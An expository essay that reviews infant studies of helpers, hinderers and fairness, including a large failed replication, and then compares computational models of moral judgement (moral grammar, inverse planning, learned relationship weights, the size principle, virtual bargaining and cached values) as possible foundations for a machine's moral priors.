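This pattern fits the gaze explanation well but not the bouncing explanation. The second row also fails to replicate Scarf's finding, since the infants in his study had chosen the helper in those videos. But the most important comparison, between the two new films, is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Hamlin also excluded 34 infants from the two loose-gaze conditions and 19 from the other two, most often because of fussiness, and such uneven losses can affect a result this close. The experiment makes it unlikely that bouncing explains everything, but it is weaker evidence that gaze explains the infants' choices.

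If gaze does matter, the result fits the proposal well. Pushing the climber uphill helps only if the climber wants to go up, so an infant who responds to the climber's gaze is combining an action with a goal.

### The replication record

Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. Salvadori and colleagues (2015) twice failed to reproduce a related experiment, in which a protagonist struggles to open a box, one puppet opens it, and another slams it shut. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) found no preference for the hill helper among 15-month-olds. Several other groups also reported null results.

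Margoni and Surian's 2018 meta-analysis combined published and unpublished studies of helping, physical harm and fairness. About 68 per cent of infants and toddlers preferred the more prosocial agent, or 64 per cent after a correction for publication bias, the tendency for studies that find no effect to go unpublished. Woo, Tan and Hamlin counted at least 15 later papers, 13 of which reported a preference in at least one condition. This count is generous, because a paper that tested several conditions is included among the 13 even if only one showed a preference.

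The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together. Following a preregistered plan, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months at 37 laboratories on five continents and included 567 in the analysis. When the climber had goals, 49.34 per cent of infants preferred the helper. When an inanimate object took the climber's place, 55.85 per cent preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other.

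This is strong evidence against the hill effect as Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported it. Even if only half of the included infants saw the social version, the margin of error around 49.34 per cent would be about six percentage points either way, so the corrected estimate of 64 per cent falls outside it. Hamlin was the senior author, so hostility to the idea cannot explain the failure to replicate. The exclusion rate of 44 per cent looks high, though Hamlin's own 2015 experiments lost 35 per cent of infants. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates suggested, does not exist, or develops later.

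Later meta-analyses have not overturned the broader claim that infants prefer prosocial agents. Tan (2024), in *Prosocial evaluation*, revisited Margoni and Surian's data and searched for newer studies. Margoni and Tan (2026), in *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, combined 181 effect sizes, partly in response to the ManyBabies failure. According to Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, the overall preference still looks robust when the failures are included. For the hill scenario, though, one large study with a fixed plan should count for more than an average of many small ones, because averaging does not remove biases that the small studies share. If the effect is real, it is most likely to appear in other scenarios.

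### Helpers who slip once

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin chose a scenario where earlier results had been stronger. A toy bear bounces a ball and loses it. One rabbit rolls the ball back to the bear, and another runs off with it. The 11-month-olds watched at home over a video call. Both rabbits then appeared on screen for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" Experimenters who did not know which rabbit had helped timed how long each infant looked at each rabbit.

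In the first experiment, each rabbit acted four times, always in the same way. In the other two, each rabbit acted five times, and one of the pair broke its pattern once, either at the end or at the start.

| What the infants saw | Share of looking at the more helpful rabbit | Infants who looked at it more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both rabbits consistent | 61% | 22 of 24 |
| One rabbit changes on its last act | 54% | 27 of 48 |
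| One rabbit differs on its first act | 52% | 35 of 69 |

The first row shows a clear success, soon after the ManyBabies replication failed. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin offer several reasons for the difference. The effect may be larger with the ball story than with the hill and box stories that most replications have used. Recording where infants look gives 30 seconds of data, while a reach gives one choice. The ManyBabies infants also had to take a toy from a stranger shortly after the Covid lockdowns, when many had met few people outside their families. Any of these explanations may be right, but they were proposed after the results were known. Also, 24 infants is a small group, and the 2007 results were just as lopsided before ManyBabies failed to replicate them.

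The results for the inconsistent rabbits weaken the proposal more. When the inconsistent act came last, infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit in the analysis planned in advance (12.0 seconds against 9.6), but the other two analyses found no reliable preference. Infants also showed no reliable sign of noticing the change, and they could have done as well by responding only to the consistent rabbit. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no preference on any measure.

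Almost everyone a child meets is sometimes kind and sometimes not, so a prior that stops working after one exception in five acts would be of little use for judging them. In a study by Yucel and colleagues, even four-year-olds did not distinguish inconsistent characters from consistent ones, and only older children reliably did. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin suggest that young children may need a reason for a change in a character's behavior, such as a different recipient, before they can make sense of it.

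### Intentions, harm and deserving

The better evidence for the proposal comes from experiments in which infants seem to consider more than the outcome. Woo, Tan and Hamlin describe one in which eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that tried and failed to help open a box over one that tried and failed to keep it shut, even though the helper's box stayed closed and the hinderer's box opened. Five-month-olds showed no preference. Ten-month-olds preferred an agent that tried to prevent harm to one that prevented it by accident.

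In an experiment by Woo and Spelke, a protagonist struggled to open a box with a toy inside, and then the toy moved to a different box. Fifteen-month-olds preferred the puppet that opened the new box, where the toy was, while eight-month-olds preferred the one that opened the old box. This matches a known change in how infants understand actions. Younger infants tend to take opening the box as the goal, while older ones see it as a means to get the toy. If the result holds up, a better model of what someone wants changes how a child evaluates the help. The proposal predicts this kind of dependence, and the puppets' movements can't explain the difference between the age groups, because both saw the same ones.

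Infants also respond to physical harm. In a study by Buon and colleagues, ten-month-olds more readily accepted toys from a person who had comforted someone and kicked a backpack than from a person who had kicked someone and comforted the backpack. Both people had kicked and comforted, so the infants apparently registered whether each action was directed at a person or at the backpack.

A 2011 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues on how infants react to antisocial puppets is the closest in this literature to the case of the burglar at the door. Infants first saw a puppet behave badly, then saw one character treat it well and another treat it badly. Five-month-olds preferred the character that treated the wrongdoer well, while eight-month-olds preferred the one that treated it badly. By eight months, then, infants may judge an act partly by what its recipient has done before, although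 a past offence is a much simpler matter than a right to enter a house.

All these studies are small, and many share authors. After the ManyBabies result, it would be rash to rely on any one of them. But their stories differ a good deal, and the agents were variously people, puppets or cartoons, so it is hard to attribute all the results to a single visual feature such as bouncing.

### Fairness and one's own side

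Schmidt and Sommerville (2011) showed 15-month-olds a person sharing out four crackers, either two and two or three and one. The infants looked longer at the unequal split, but not when there was nobody to receive the crackers. Woo, Tan and Hamlin list similar findings in infants aged 4 to 21 months. Liking people for being fair seems to come later. In a study by Geraci and Surian, 16-month-olds reached for the fair distributor, but 10-month-olds did not.

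Experience may be responsible for some of this. Ziv and Sommerville (2017) studied 150 infants aged 6 to 15 months and found that the expectation of fairness emerged between 6 and 12 months. Around that time, infants who had begun to share were more likely to have it. At later ages, having siblings predicted how strongly infants reacted. Woo, Tan and Hamlin suggest that the youngest infants may also fail because they have trouble keeping track of larger numbers of things, and four crackers may be too many. This could explain why the expectation appears late, but it less easily explains the link with siblings.

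Infants' evaluations also depend on whether the recipient is like them. Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2013) let infants choose between two foods, then introduced puppets that shared or did not share their taste. Nine- and 14-month-olds preferred characters that helped the puppet with the same taste and characters that harmed the puppet with the other taste. In a study by Burns and Sommerville, white 15-month-olds chose a fair distributor over an unfair one more often when the unfair one had favoured an Asian recipient than when she had favoured a white one. If such preferences are evidence of early concern for others, they are also evidence of early partiality, though whether a machine should copy that partiality is a separate question.

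### Liking without expecting

The studies of objects are about what infants expect, but for help and harm, infants seem to develop an early liking for one kind of agent without forming a general prediction about what agents will do. In the studies that Woo, Tan and Hamlin review, infants generally looked equally long after helping and after hindering, as though they found both equally likely. They also showed no sign of expecting agents to avoid harming one another.

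The hill result is awkward for a proposal that contrasts a model of the world with a preference, because taken at face value it is a preference. That preference does depend on a model of the climber's goal and the other shape's effect on it. The fairness results fit the comparison with physics better, because infants seem to expect equal shares. Another result that fits better is that ten-month-olds looked longer when the climber itself approached the hinderer, as if they had expected it to go to the helper.

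Research on apes shows that an animal can recognize helpers without preferring them. Krupenye and Hare reported in 2018 that bonobos, among the most tolerant of the apes, could tell helpers from hinderers in similar displays but preferred the hinderers, perhaps because they looked dominant. A machine could likewise represent helping and hindering accurately but attach the wrong value to them.

### Four readings of the same behaviour

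Woo, Tan and Hamlin think the evidence as a whole shows a "moral core", a set of early abilities to understand and evaluate morally relevant acts that later teaching builds on. They argue that infants so young have had little chance to learn these abilities. By six months, however, babies have already tried and failed to get things, received help, and felt pleased or cross about what happened, so they could be extending their own experience to the puppets. The results with three-month-olds make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

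In 2025, Geraci, Surian and colleagues reported a result from much younger infants. Newborns about five days old, with very little time to learn about helping, looked longer at animations of one shape helping another up a hill than at animations of one pushing another down. But the newborns' preference was between events, and older infants, who supposedly have more of the same ability, look at the two events equally. The newborns may just have found it more interesting to see two things move along together.

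Powell and Spelke favour a similar account, in which infants look for sociable agents and the adults watching supply the moral content. They found that infants prefer agents that imitate others, including agents that copy a movement up a hill. In the hill scene, the helper moves in the same direction as the climber, while the hinderer moves against it. Woo, Tan and Hamlin object that imitation cannot explain why infants favour fair distributors or those who protect a victim, since these agents copy nobody. The objection is good for those studies but weaker for the ball story, where the helpful rabbit returns the ball like a willing playmate and the other rabbit leaves, so the helpful rabbit is also the sociable one.

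Thomas, Powell and others propose that infants who see one character help another infer a relationship between the two. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) compare this with the idea that infants see the helper as kind in general. They tested 14- and 15-month-olds, 52 in each of four experiments. Infants watched one character help a target push a boulder up a hill and another push the target back down. In a new scene, a wall blocked the same target's path, and one of the two characters moved the wall away. Infants looked longer when the former hinderer moved it than when the former helper did (20.9 seconds versus 17.2), which suggests they expected the helper to help again.

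In the second experiment, a new character needed help. If infants had thought of the helper as kind, they should again have been surprised to see the hinderer move the wall, but they looked for almost the same time whichever character moved it (19.4 and 19.6 seconds). This null result may only mean that the infants lost track when the characters changed. The third experiment, in which the helper could assist either its old partner or a newcomer, did not settle the question. Infants showed no expectation about which it would choose, but Pepe and colleagues point out that the infants had no way to know whether the helper cared even more for the newcomer.

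The fourth experiment supplied that information. A helper favored B over A and C over B, and then had to choose between A and C, which the infants had never seen together. An infant who tracks only how kind the helper is has no reason to expect either choice, but one who ranks the helper's attachments can infer that it should choose C. Pepe and colleagues conclude from the four experiments that infants use helping to infer both the existence and the strength of a relationship. Other researchers have found that infants carry expectations over to new recipients. For instance, after seeing a character hinder someone, toddlers stop expecting it to share fairly. But they don't expect it to share unfairly, as they should if they thought it was bad in general.

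The remaining interpretation, which fits Sommerville's findings best, is that infants learn these expectations early from their own experience of giving and taking. It explains their link with sharing and having siblings, and why expectations of fairness appear gradually. It is least able to explain the findings from newborns and three-month-olds, which are also the ones most in need of replication by independent laboratories.

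### What a designer could take from this

The readings imply different starting points for a machine. If there is a moral core, the machine would start with concepts of agents, goals and intentions, a positive value for advancing someone's goal, a negative value for blocking it, and a default of equal shares. This would prevent some simple mistakes, such as judging by outcome alone. But the machine would still misjudge handing the key to the burglar, because doing so advances the burglar's goal. It would also need something like the eight-month-olds' sensitivity to what the recipient has done, and the idea of a right to enter. None of these experiments shows an infant precursor to that idea.

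If Powell and Spelke are right, copying the infant prior would be a mistake, because a machine that favoured agents for moving in step with others would rate the burglar's accomplice favourably. The relationship account offers something more useful, a record of who cares about whom and how much. A machine could use that record to predict that the giver of the key will help his friend again, but it would still need another source for the judgement that he shouldn't. On the learning account, designers should focus on training, and a system that has only read about sharing may lack what infants gain by giving things up.

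If infants do not show the hill effect in their first year, the claim that people are born with a preference for helpers would lose its best-known support. The comparison with physics would also be weaker, because the remaining results vary with the measure and the story. The evidence from other experiments that infants understand agents and goals would remain, as would the evidence that children expect fairness in their second year and the signs that toddlers judge help by what the other person wanted.

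This may be enough for a machine. The proposal needs a prior that makes goals and intentions more likely than keys to explain people's approval, and it does not matter whether a child would have that prior at five days or at two years. The infant evidence falls short on the *moral* part of the prior. Infants may have a model of agents and goals, and perhaps a rough sense of fair shares, but the rule that a resident may have the key and a burglar may not has to come from somewhere else.

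## How moral judgements could be built from parts

The rule about the resident and the burglar involves a giver, a recipient, an act, a house and somebody's right to it. Premise 3 also includes the claim that people reach moral verdicts by combining parts like these. Cognitive scientists have spelled out several versions of this idea precisely enough to test, and the design of one of the earliest comes from linguistics.

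### From a story to an act tree

An English speaker can tell that a new sentence is badly formed without being able to state the rule it breaks. Linguists explain this by supposing that the speaker unconsciously divides the sentence into parts and applies a grammar to them. John Mikhail, a legal scholar, thinks people judge acts in the same way. In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), he describes moral judgement as an innate computation that people cannot observe in themselves.

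His main examples are two trolley problems, thought experiments in which a runaway train is about to kill five men. In the Bystander case, someone can flip a switch to turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the Footbridge case, the only way to stop the train is to throw a man off a bridge into its path. In an early experiment, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke put these cases to 40 people. Most allowed flipping the switch and most rejected throwing the man (a correlation of about 0.85 between case and verdict). They had trouble explaining the difference, and one wrote, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario."

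In Mikhail's account, the mind builds a description of an act before judging it, and the verdict depends on that description. The mind puts the events in order, works out which caused which, and marks the good and bad effects. It then infers what the agent intends, presuming that he wants the good effects and not the bad ones. Anything he must bring about to achieve the good effect is a means, and a bad effect that isn't needed to achieve it is a side effect. The resulting description is structured as a tree, and parts of it fall under concepts much like those of law, such as homicide and battery, which is contact with someone's body without their consent.

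| Part of the tree | Bystander | Footbridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First act | Throwing the switch | Throwing the man (battery) |
| Further means | The train turns | The train hits the man (battery) |
| End | The train does not kill the five | The train does not kill the five |
| Side effects | The train hits the man (battery); he dies (homicide) | The man dies (homicide) |

The man's death is a side effect in both cases. On the footbridge, his body stops the train, but the plan would work just as well if he survived. The trees differ because the battery is on the path to the goal in the Footbridge case and off that path in the Bystander case.

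A few rules then apply to the tree. Battery and homicide are forbidden, rescue is sometimes required, and most other acts are allowed. The doctrine of double effect is the rule that separates the two cases. *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Cushman, 2014) gives a wartime example. An army may sometimes carry out an attack that it foresees will harm civilians, but it may not target civilians to break the enemy's will, even if that would save more civilians overall. The same rule applies here as in the railway cases because the tree has the same shape.

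The same analysis applies to the key example. The giver passes the key, the door opens, and the man goes in and gets what he wants. If the occupant has not agreed, the entry is a trespass and a means to the giver's end, as the collision is in the footbridge case. If the man lives there, the tree has the same shape but contains no trespass. If the giver honestly mistakes a burglar for the owner, he does not intend a trespass. The grammar can therefore represent consent, which the infant studies did not find, because consent is part of its definitions of battery and trespass.

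The burning house is a harder case. A stranger who goes in to save a child still enters without consent and as a means to a good end, but he is right to do so. Lawyers treat such cases under necessity, one of several areas of law that Mikhail analyses into ends, means and side effects. A moral grammar would also need a rule for necessity, and a ranking that determines when that rule overrides the others.

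### How good is the evidence for a grammar?

Bystander and Footbridge are not enough to establish a grammar, because they differ in more than the position of the battery. Footbridge also involves pushing a person, while Bystander involves pushing a lever. A web survey that Hauser, Cushman and colleagues published in 2007 included a better-matched pair of cases. In both, a man throws a switch that sends the train round a loop leading back to the five. In one, the only thing on the loop that can stop the train is a heavy man. In the other, a heavy object will stop it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object.

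About 56 per cent of people allowed the switch when the man was the means, and 72 per cent when his death was a side effect. This 16-point gap is much smaller than the 73-point gap for the standard pair (85 per cent and 12 per cent). People seem to distinguish means from side effects when the physical act is the same, as the grammar predicts. But most of the gap in the standard pair probably comes from something else, such as the use of personal force.

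Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*, used web surveys and data from patients with brain damage to compare four models of moral judgement. They concluded that at least some moral judgements are universal, that they depend on principles people cannot access, and that nobody could have learned these principles from explicit teaching. But according to Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, researchers still understand the variation between cultures poorly, and it is an open question whether any moral universals exist.

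Cushman regards the pattern of means and side effects as well established but notes that psychologists have several rival explanations for it. In most of these explanations, the pattern is an accidental by-product of how the mind works rather than a moral principle that people hold. A by-product could still show that people represent means and ends separately, which is all premise 3 requires, but it would be a poor reason to build double effect into a machine.

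### Working out who means well

Mikhail's grammar simply presumes that agents intend the good effects of what they do. Observers can often do better by inferring intentions from behaviour. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, turned inverse planning into a model of how people recognise helping. In simplified form, an agent $j$ who may help another agent $i$ has the reward

$$R_j = w\,R_i - c$$

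where $R_i$ is what $i$ gains, $c$ is the cost to $j$ of acting, and $w$ is how much $j$ cares about $i$. A helper has a positive $w$ and a hinderer a negative one. Helping is therefore not any particular movement. Pushing someone towards a goal, clearing the path and stepping aside can all raise $R_i$.

Suppose that handing over the key costs the giver 1 and that the man at the door gains 4 by getting in. People don't always choose the best option, so the model makes better options only more probable. With a logistic function like the one in the reward model, the chance that the giver helps is

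$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4w-1)}}$$

An observer who sees the key change hands can use the same model to infer the giver's attitude from his action. Suppose she first thinks the giver is equally likely to be kind ($w = 0.5$), indifferent ($w = 0$) or hostile ($w = -0.5$). The probabilities of helping are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05 respectively. By Bayes' rule, her belief that he is kind rises from 0.33 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27 + 0.05), or about 0.70.

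If the man is instead a burglar, and a resident loses 10 when he gets the key, the giver's reward becomes $w(4 - 10) - 1$. The kind giver, whose $w$ has not changed, now hands over the key with a probability of only 0.02. The giver needs no new training, because the resident's loss is just another term in the sum.

| Giver's attitude | Value of $w$ | Gives key to resident | Knowingly gives key to burglar |
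| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Hostile | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

The last column also changes what an observer should conclude. If she sees someone knowingly give the key to a burglar, her belief that the giver is hostile rises from 0.33 to about 0.75. If the giver thinks the burglar lives there, she should use the third column instead, because the giver's choice depends on his own beliefs about the house. She then concludes, as before, that the giver is probably kind. A burglar who is locked out of his own flat also gets the key, because nobody loses anything.

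### Do people reason this way?

Ullman and colleagues tested the model on 20 adults, who watched short films of a small agent and a large one moving around a maze. The maze contained a flower, a tree and, in half of the 24 scenarios, a boulder. The small agent was heading for one of the plants. The large agent could push the small one and the boulder, and its goal might be to reach a plant itself or to help or hinder the small agent. Each film stopped at four points, and each time people said what they thought the large agent's goal was.

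The rival model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and how far each had moved. The researchers fitted the weights on these cues directly to people's answers. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with those answers.

| Goal of the large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
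| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Cues are enough to tell that something is heading for a tree, but they are much worse for telling help from hindrance. People were often certain which it was, while the cue model was close to fifty-fifty. The difference was bigger on new kinds of scenes. After the cue model was fitted to scenarios where no boulder moved, its answers correlated only 0.42 with people's answers in scenarios where one did. When it was fitted to moving-boulder scenarios and tested on the others, the correlation was 0.36. The proposal predicts this failure for a learner without the right parts, although the model had only ten cues, which is very few by the standards of modern machine learning.

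The planning model also made mistakes. In one scenario, the large agent gives the small one a single push towards a flower it has nearly reached. People take this as a clear sign of helping, but the model does not, because the small agent would have got there anyway and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help when they think success is very unlikely, whereas in their model an agent helps only if the other has some chance of a worthwhile reward. Both errors suggest that people consider the willingness to help, not only its expected benefit.

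Helping and hindering look different in the films, so viewers could tell them apart without considering the characters' minds. Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, ruled this out with a puppet show in which the actions were identical and only the characters' minds differed. A lion repeatedly took one of two toys, say the duck rather than the flower. Doors then blocked both toys, and two elephants took turns to help. One always opened the door to the duck, and the other always opened the door to the flower.

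Opening the duck's door is the more helpful act only if the lion prefers ducks and the elephant knows it. In a second condition, the elephants were offstage while the lion chose, so they could not know its preference. In a third, they watched, but the duck had been the only toy there, so taking it revealed no preference. The researchers removed parts of the inverse-planning model to predict how infants would choose if they reasoned more simply. The figures are the percentages of ten-month-olds expected to pick the elephant that opened the duck's door. The last row shows the actual choices of 30 infants per condition.

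| What the observer takes into account | Preference, elephants know | Preference, elephants don't know | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference and knowledge | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Preference only | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Any toy the lion took before | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Nothing relevant | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Infants' choices | 80 | 47 | 47 |

With these percentages, the infants' choices are about 220 times as probable under the full model as under the one that ignores knowledge, and about 260 times as probable as under random choice. The ratios describe only these 90 infants and do not show whether another laboratory would see the same behaviour, which matters after the failure of the hill experiment. The design is still a good template for testing machines, because a rule that attaches approval to opening doors cannot give different verdicts on the same door-opening.

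*On the Nature and Origin of Intuitive Theories* (Ullman, 2015) develops models of intuitive physics and intuitive psychology within one framework, and argues against the view that recognising social goals is pure classification. As a model of morality, though, the worked example is incomplete, because it counts everyone's welfare but includes no right to keep strangers out. If the burglar gains 20 from the silver instead of 4, while the resident still loses 10, the kind giver's reward is $0.5 \times (20 - 10) - 1 = 4$, and he hands over the key with a probability of 0.98.

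### Learning whom to care about

The single weight $w$ is also too simple. Someone who gives the burglar a weight of 0.5 and the resident a weight of 0 will hand over the key 73 per cent of the time, as an accomplice would. A realistic observer needs a separate weight for each pair of people, and nobody could learn all of these one by one.

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that people derive these weights from a few general principles. A person $i$ judges an outcome by

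$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} R_j$$

where $R$ is each person's own welfare, $\gamma_i$ is how much $i$ cares about others compared with herself, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight she gives to person $j$. This is a "recursive utility calculus", because other people's utilities are ingredients of her own. The weights come from

$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p f^p(i,j)$$

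Here $f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if the two people have relationship $p$ and 0 otherwise, $w_i^p$ is the importance that $i$ attaches to that relationship, and $\phi_{ij}$ is any remaining personal feeling. The model has six principles: self, kin, one's own group, all people, people one trades favours with, and members of a wider cooperative community. If Anna gives kin a weight of 0.5 and all people a weight of 0.1, a stranger counts for 0.1 and her brother for 0.6. A cousin she has never met also counts for 0.6 as soon as she learns he exists.

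A child cannot see these weights but can infer them from what people do, again using inverse planning. The inference is hierarchical, meaning the child learns about individuals and their group at the same time. She assumes that people's weights vary around their group's average, so she can learn something about the rest of the group by watching a few members.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated this with 20 artificial agents in two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, no two alike, most of them made by its relatives and other members of its group. It soon recovered the moral weights of the agents it saw often, but remained unsure about the other group. It also had trouble working out which individuals traded favours, because such ties were few and it could not observe them directly.

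The simulation shows that a learner of this design can infer a moral theory from behaviour, but it doesn't show that children do. The researchers gave the learner the six principles, told it who was kin and who belonged to which group, and generated every choice from the formula it had to recover. If the list lacks a principle, such as respect for somebody's home, the learner has to explain the behaviour with the principles it was given. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open whether people are born sensitive to the principles or build them from a richer set of possible concepts.

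Knowing what others value does not yet give the learner values of its own. For this, the model has two "meta-values", preferences about which moral theory to hold. Under external alignment, the learner moves its weights towards those of the people it values, by maximising

$$-\sum_i \alpha_{Li} \sum_p (w_L^p - w_i^p)^2$$

where $L$ is the learner. A child attached only to her mother first adopts her mother's weights. If these include caring about the neighbours, the child begins to value the neighbours too, and then to learn from them. Copying of this sort differs from preference fine-tuning in what the learner copies, which is the weights behind people's choices rather than the choices themselves.

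A learner that relies on external alignment can only mix moral theories its society already has, but internal alignment lets it change its weights to fit its feelings about particular people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' example is Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a man escaping slavery, and can no longer reconcile that fondness with a theory that discounts black people. In the simulations, an attachment to a cooperative outsider shifted weight towards the wider cooperative community. When the outsider did not belong to that community either, the only consistent solution was to put a high weight on all people.

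The same mechanism can also narrow moral concern. A simulated learner that came to hate one member of its own group ended up caring only about relatives and personal allies, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that a demagogue, like a saint, can serve as a moral exemplar. A designer who built these meta-values into an AI would therefore have to choose its early attachments carefully.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

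Weights on relationships do not amount to rules such as "do not let strangers into other people's homes". Hauser and colleagues inferred that the principles behind such rules must come from somewhere other than instruction, because they are not explicitly taught, and Mikhail takes them to be innate. Children could also learn the rules by inferring them from examples, without anyone stating them. Nichols and colleagues argued for this in 2016, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite their work as a success of hierarchical learning.

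The argument rests on what statisticians call the size principle. Suppose a child hears about five people who each did wrong through an action, such as opening a gate to a thief. A narrow rule forbids letting thieves in. A wider rule also forbids failing to keep them out, so it covers twice as many kinds of case. If the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each one is half as probable under the wider rule as under the narrow one. After five examples, the evidence favours the narrow rule by a factor of $2^5$, or 32. The child can thus learn to distinguish doing from allowing without anyone explaining the difference.

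The size principle can also help to break the tie between a rule about keys and a rule about innocent people's goals. In the preference data, the developers chose the cases and the labellers supplied only verdicts, so the absence of burglars was not evidence for either rule. It would be evidence if a parent picked examples of good help from everything the rule covers. Suppose half of the people who might want a key have no right to enter. Under the rule about keys, each example would have only a one-in-two chance of featuring someone with a right to enter, so an unbroken run of such examples becomes less likely as it grows. A learner who initially thought the rule about keys ten times as likely as the rule about goals would favour the rule about goals by about three to one after five such examples.

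Burglars are much rarer than that. If only one person in a hundred at a locked door has no right to go in, the learner needs about 230 examples before the narrower rule becomes as probable as the broader one. The size principle also doesn't favour morally relevant features. A child who has only heard about burglars in masks has the same statistical reason to conclude that the rule is about masks. This account therefore still depends on core priors, though they can be more general than an innate grammar.

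### When a rule should give way

People who know a rule also know that it has exceptions, including ones nobody has listed. For example, the hotel clerk should break his rule about keys for the guest who has collapsed. Levine and colleagues suggest that people find such exceptions by imagining what those affected would agree to. The clerk cannot ask the unconscious guest, but he knows what the guest would say. The same reasoning explains why a stranger may enter the burning house.

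In their "virtual bargaining", the decision-maker represents each person's interests and simulates a negotiation. One standard formula for the best agreement $x$ is the one with the largest product of everyone's gains,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

where $\Delta u_i(x)$ is how much better off person $i$ is than with no agreement. If the collapsed guest gains 50 from an open door and the visitor who found him gains 2, the product is 100, against zero if the clerk refuses. The burglar who gains 20 and costs the resident 10 gets nothing, since the resident would be worse off and would not agree. Agreement therefore protects the resident where a sum of welfare did not.

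Some of this protection comes from the baseline. The resident can refuse because, without an agreement, the burglar stays outside. If the baseline were a world in which anyone may walk into any house, the resident would have to offer the burglar something to keep him out. So the baseline already includes the right to a home, and a machine that simulates bargains needs to know about that right beforehand.

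A related method is universalisation, which asks what would happen if everyone acted on the same policy. A tenant who props open the front door of her building for one delivery does no harm, but if all the tenants did so, the lock would be useless. Both methods take a lot of computation, so Levine and colleagues propose that an AI system should usually rely on stored rules or stored welfare weights, and simulate a bargain only when the expected improvement is worth the extra computation. The clerk can follow his register all evening as long as something alerts him to the guest on the floor. That alert may be the hardest part to build, since a system that has to work out whether each case is exceptional saves very little computation.

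### Explaining judgement with less structure

A simpler theory holds that much of moral judgement involves no act tree. It developed from Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. As Barrett summarises that theory, fast, unconscious reactions support judgements that an act is forbidden, while slow deliberation supports saving the greater number. In separate 2013 papers, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett restated this contrast in terms of reinforcement learning. A learner can store a value for a type of act (they call this a cached or model-free value) or compute an act's value from its expected outcomes.

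A cached value changes a little with each experience:

$$V(a) \leftarrow V(a) + \eta\,\big(r - V(a)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward or punishment that followed act $a$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If a child receives −10 each time she pushes someone and her learning rate is 0.2, the value of pushing falls from 0 to −2 the first time and to −6.7 after five. A computed value is instead

$$V(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\,U(s')$$

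in which she considers each possible outcome $s'$, how probable it is and how good. On the footbridge, the computed value favours throwing the man, because four more people live. The cached value of shoving people is strongly negative. Hardly anyone has a bad history with railway switches, so the cached system has no objection in the Bystander case. This explains the most famous result in the field without means, side effects or a grammar.

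There is good evidence that cached aversion exists. In experiments that Cushman and colleagues reported in 2012, people pretended to do violent things, such as hitting an experimenter's false leg with a hammer. These people showed a stronger bodily stress response than people who only watched such acts or made similar nonviolent movements. They knew that nobody would be hurt, so computing the outcomes of their actions cannot explain the stronger response.

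Cached values cannot explain other findings, at least if the cache stores values for physical acts. Throwing a switch is the same physical act whether the man on the loop is used as a means or harmed as a side effect, but people judge the two cases differently. Similarly, opening a door is the same physical act whether or not the elephant knows which toy the lion likes. A defender of cached values could reply that people store values for richer descriptions of acts, such as "using someone" or "helping knowingly". But to apply these descriptions, the mind must first work out who intends and knows what, which is most of what the structured models do.

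Another simple possibility is that people learn morality from typical cases. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, accepts that people everywhere have moral rules but finds the evidence for an innate moral faculty unpersuasive. A sceptic of this kind can suppose that people remember clear examples of wrongdoing and judge a new case by its resemblance to them. Throwing a man off a bridge closely resembles an ordinary murder, whereas redirecting a train does not. Levine and colleagues describe much of current AI training similarly, as showing a model cases paired with judgements so that it judges a new case the way the most closely analogous one was judged.

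The learner's judgements then depend on what counts as resemblance. The resident and the burglar at the door look nearly identical, while the collapsed hotel guest looks little like the child in the fire. Resemblance gives the right answers only if the learner compares cases by who wants what, who consents and who is harmed. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) propose a view like this, in which people match events to a template of an intentional agent harming a vulnerable patient. Their template is much simpler than Mikhail's grammar, but it still has slots for an agent, a harm and a patient, and different people can be the agent or the patient. Their view supports compositional structure but casts doubt on any elaborate set of rules.

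So the findings are much clearer evidence against judgement by surface features than for any one structured model. Trolley cases are a particularly weak basis for choosing between such models, because the same answers can support rival theories when researchers sort the same dilemma differently. In *Personal and impersonal moral dilemmas*, Shabalin (2024) shows how the criteria for Greene's division between personal and impersonal cases have changed over the years, and calls for clearer ones.

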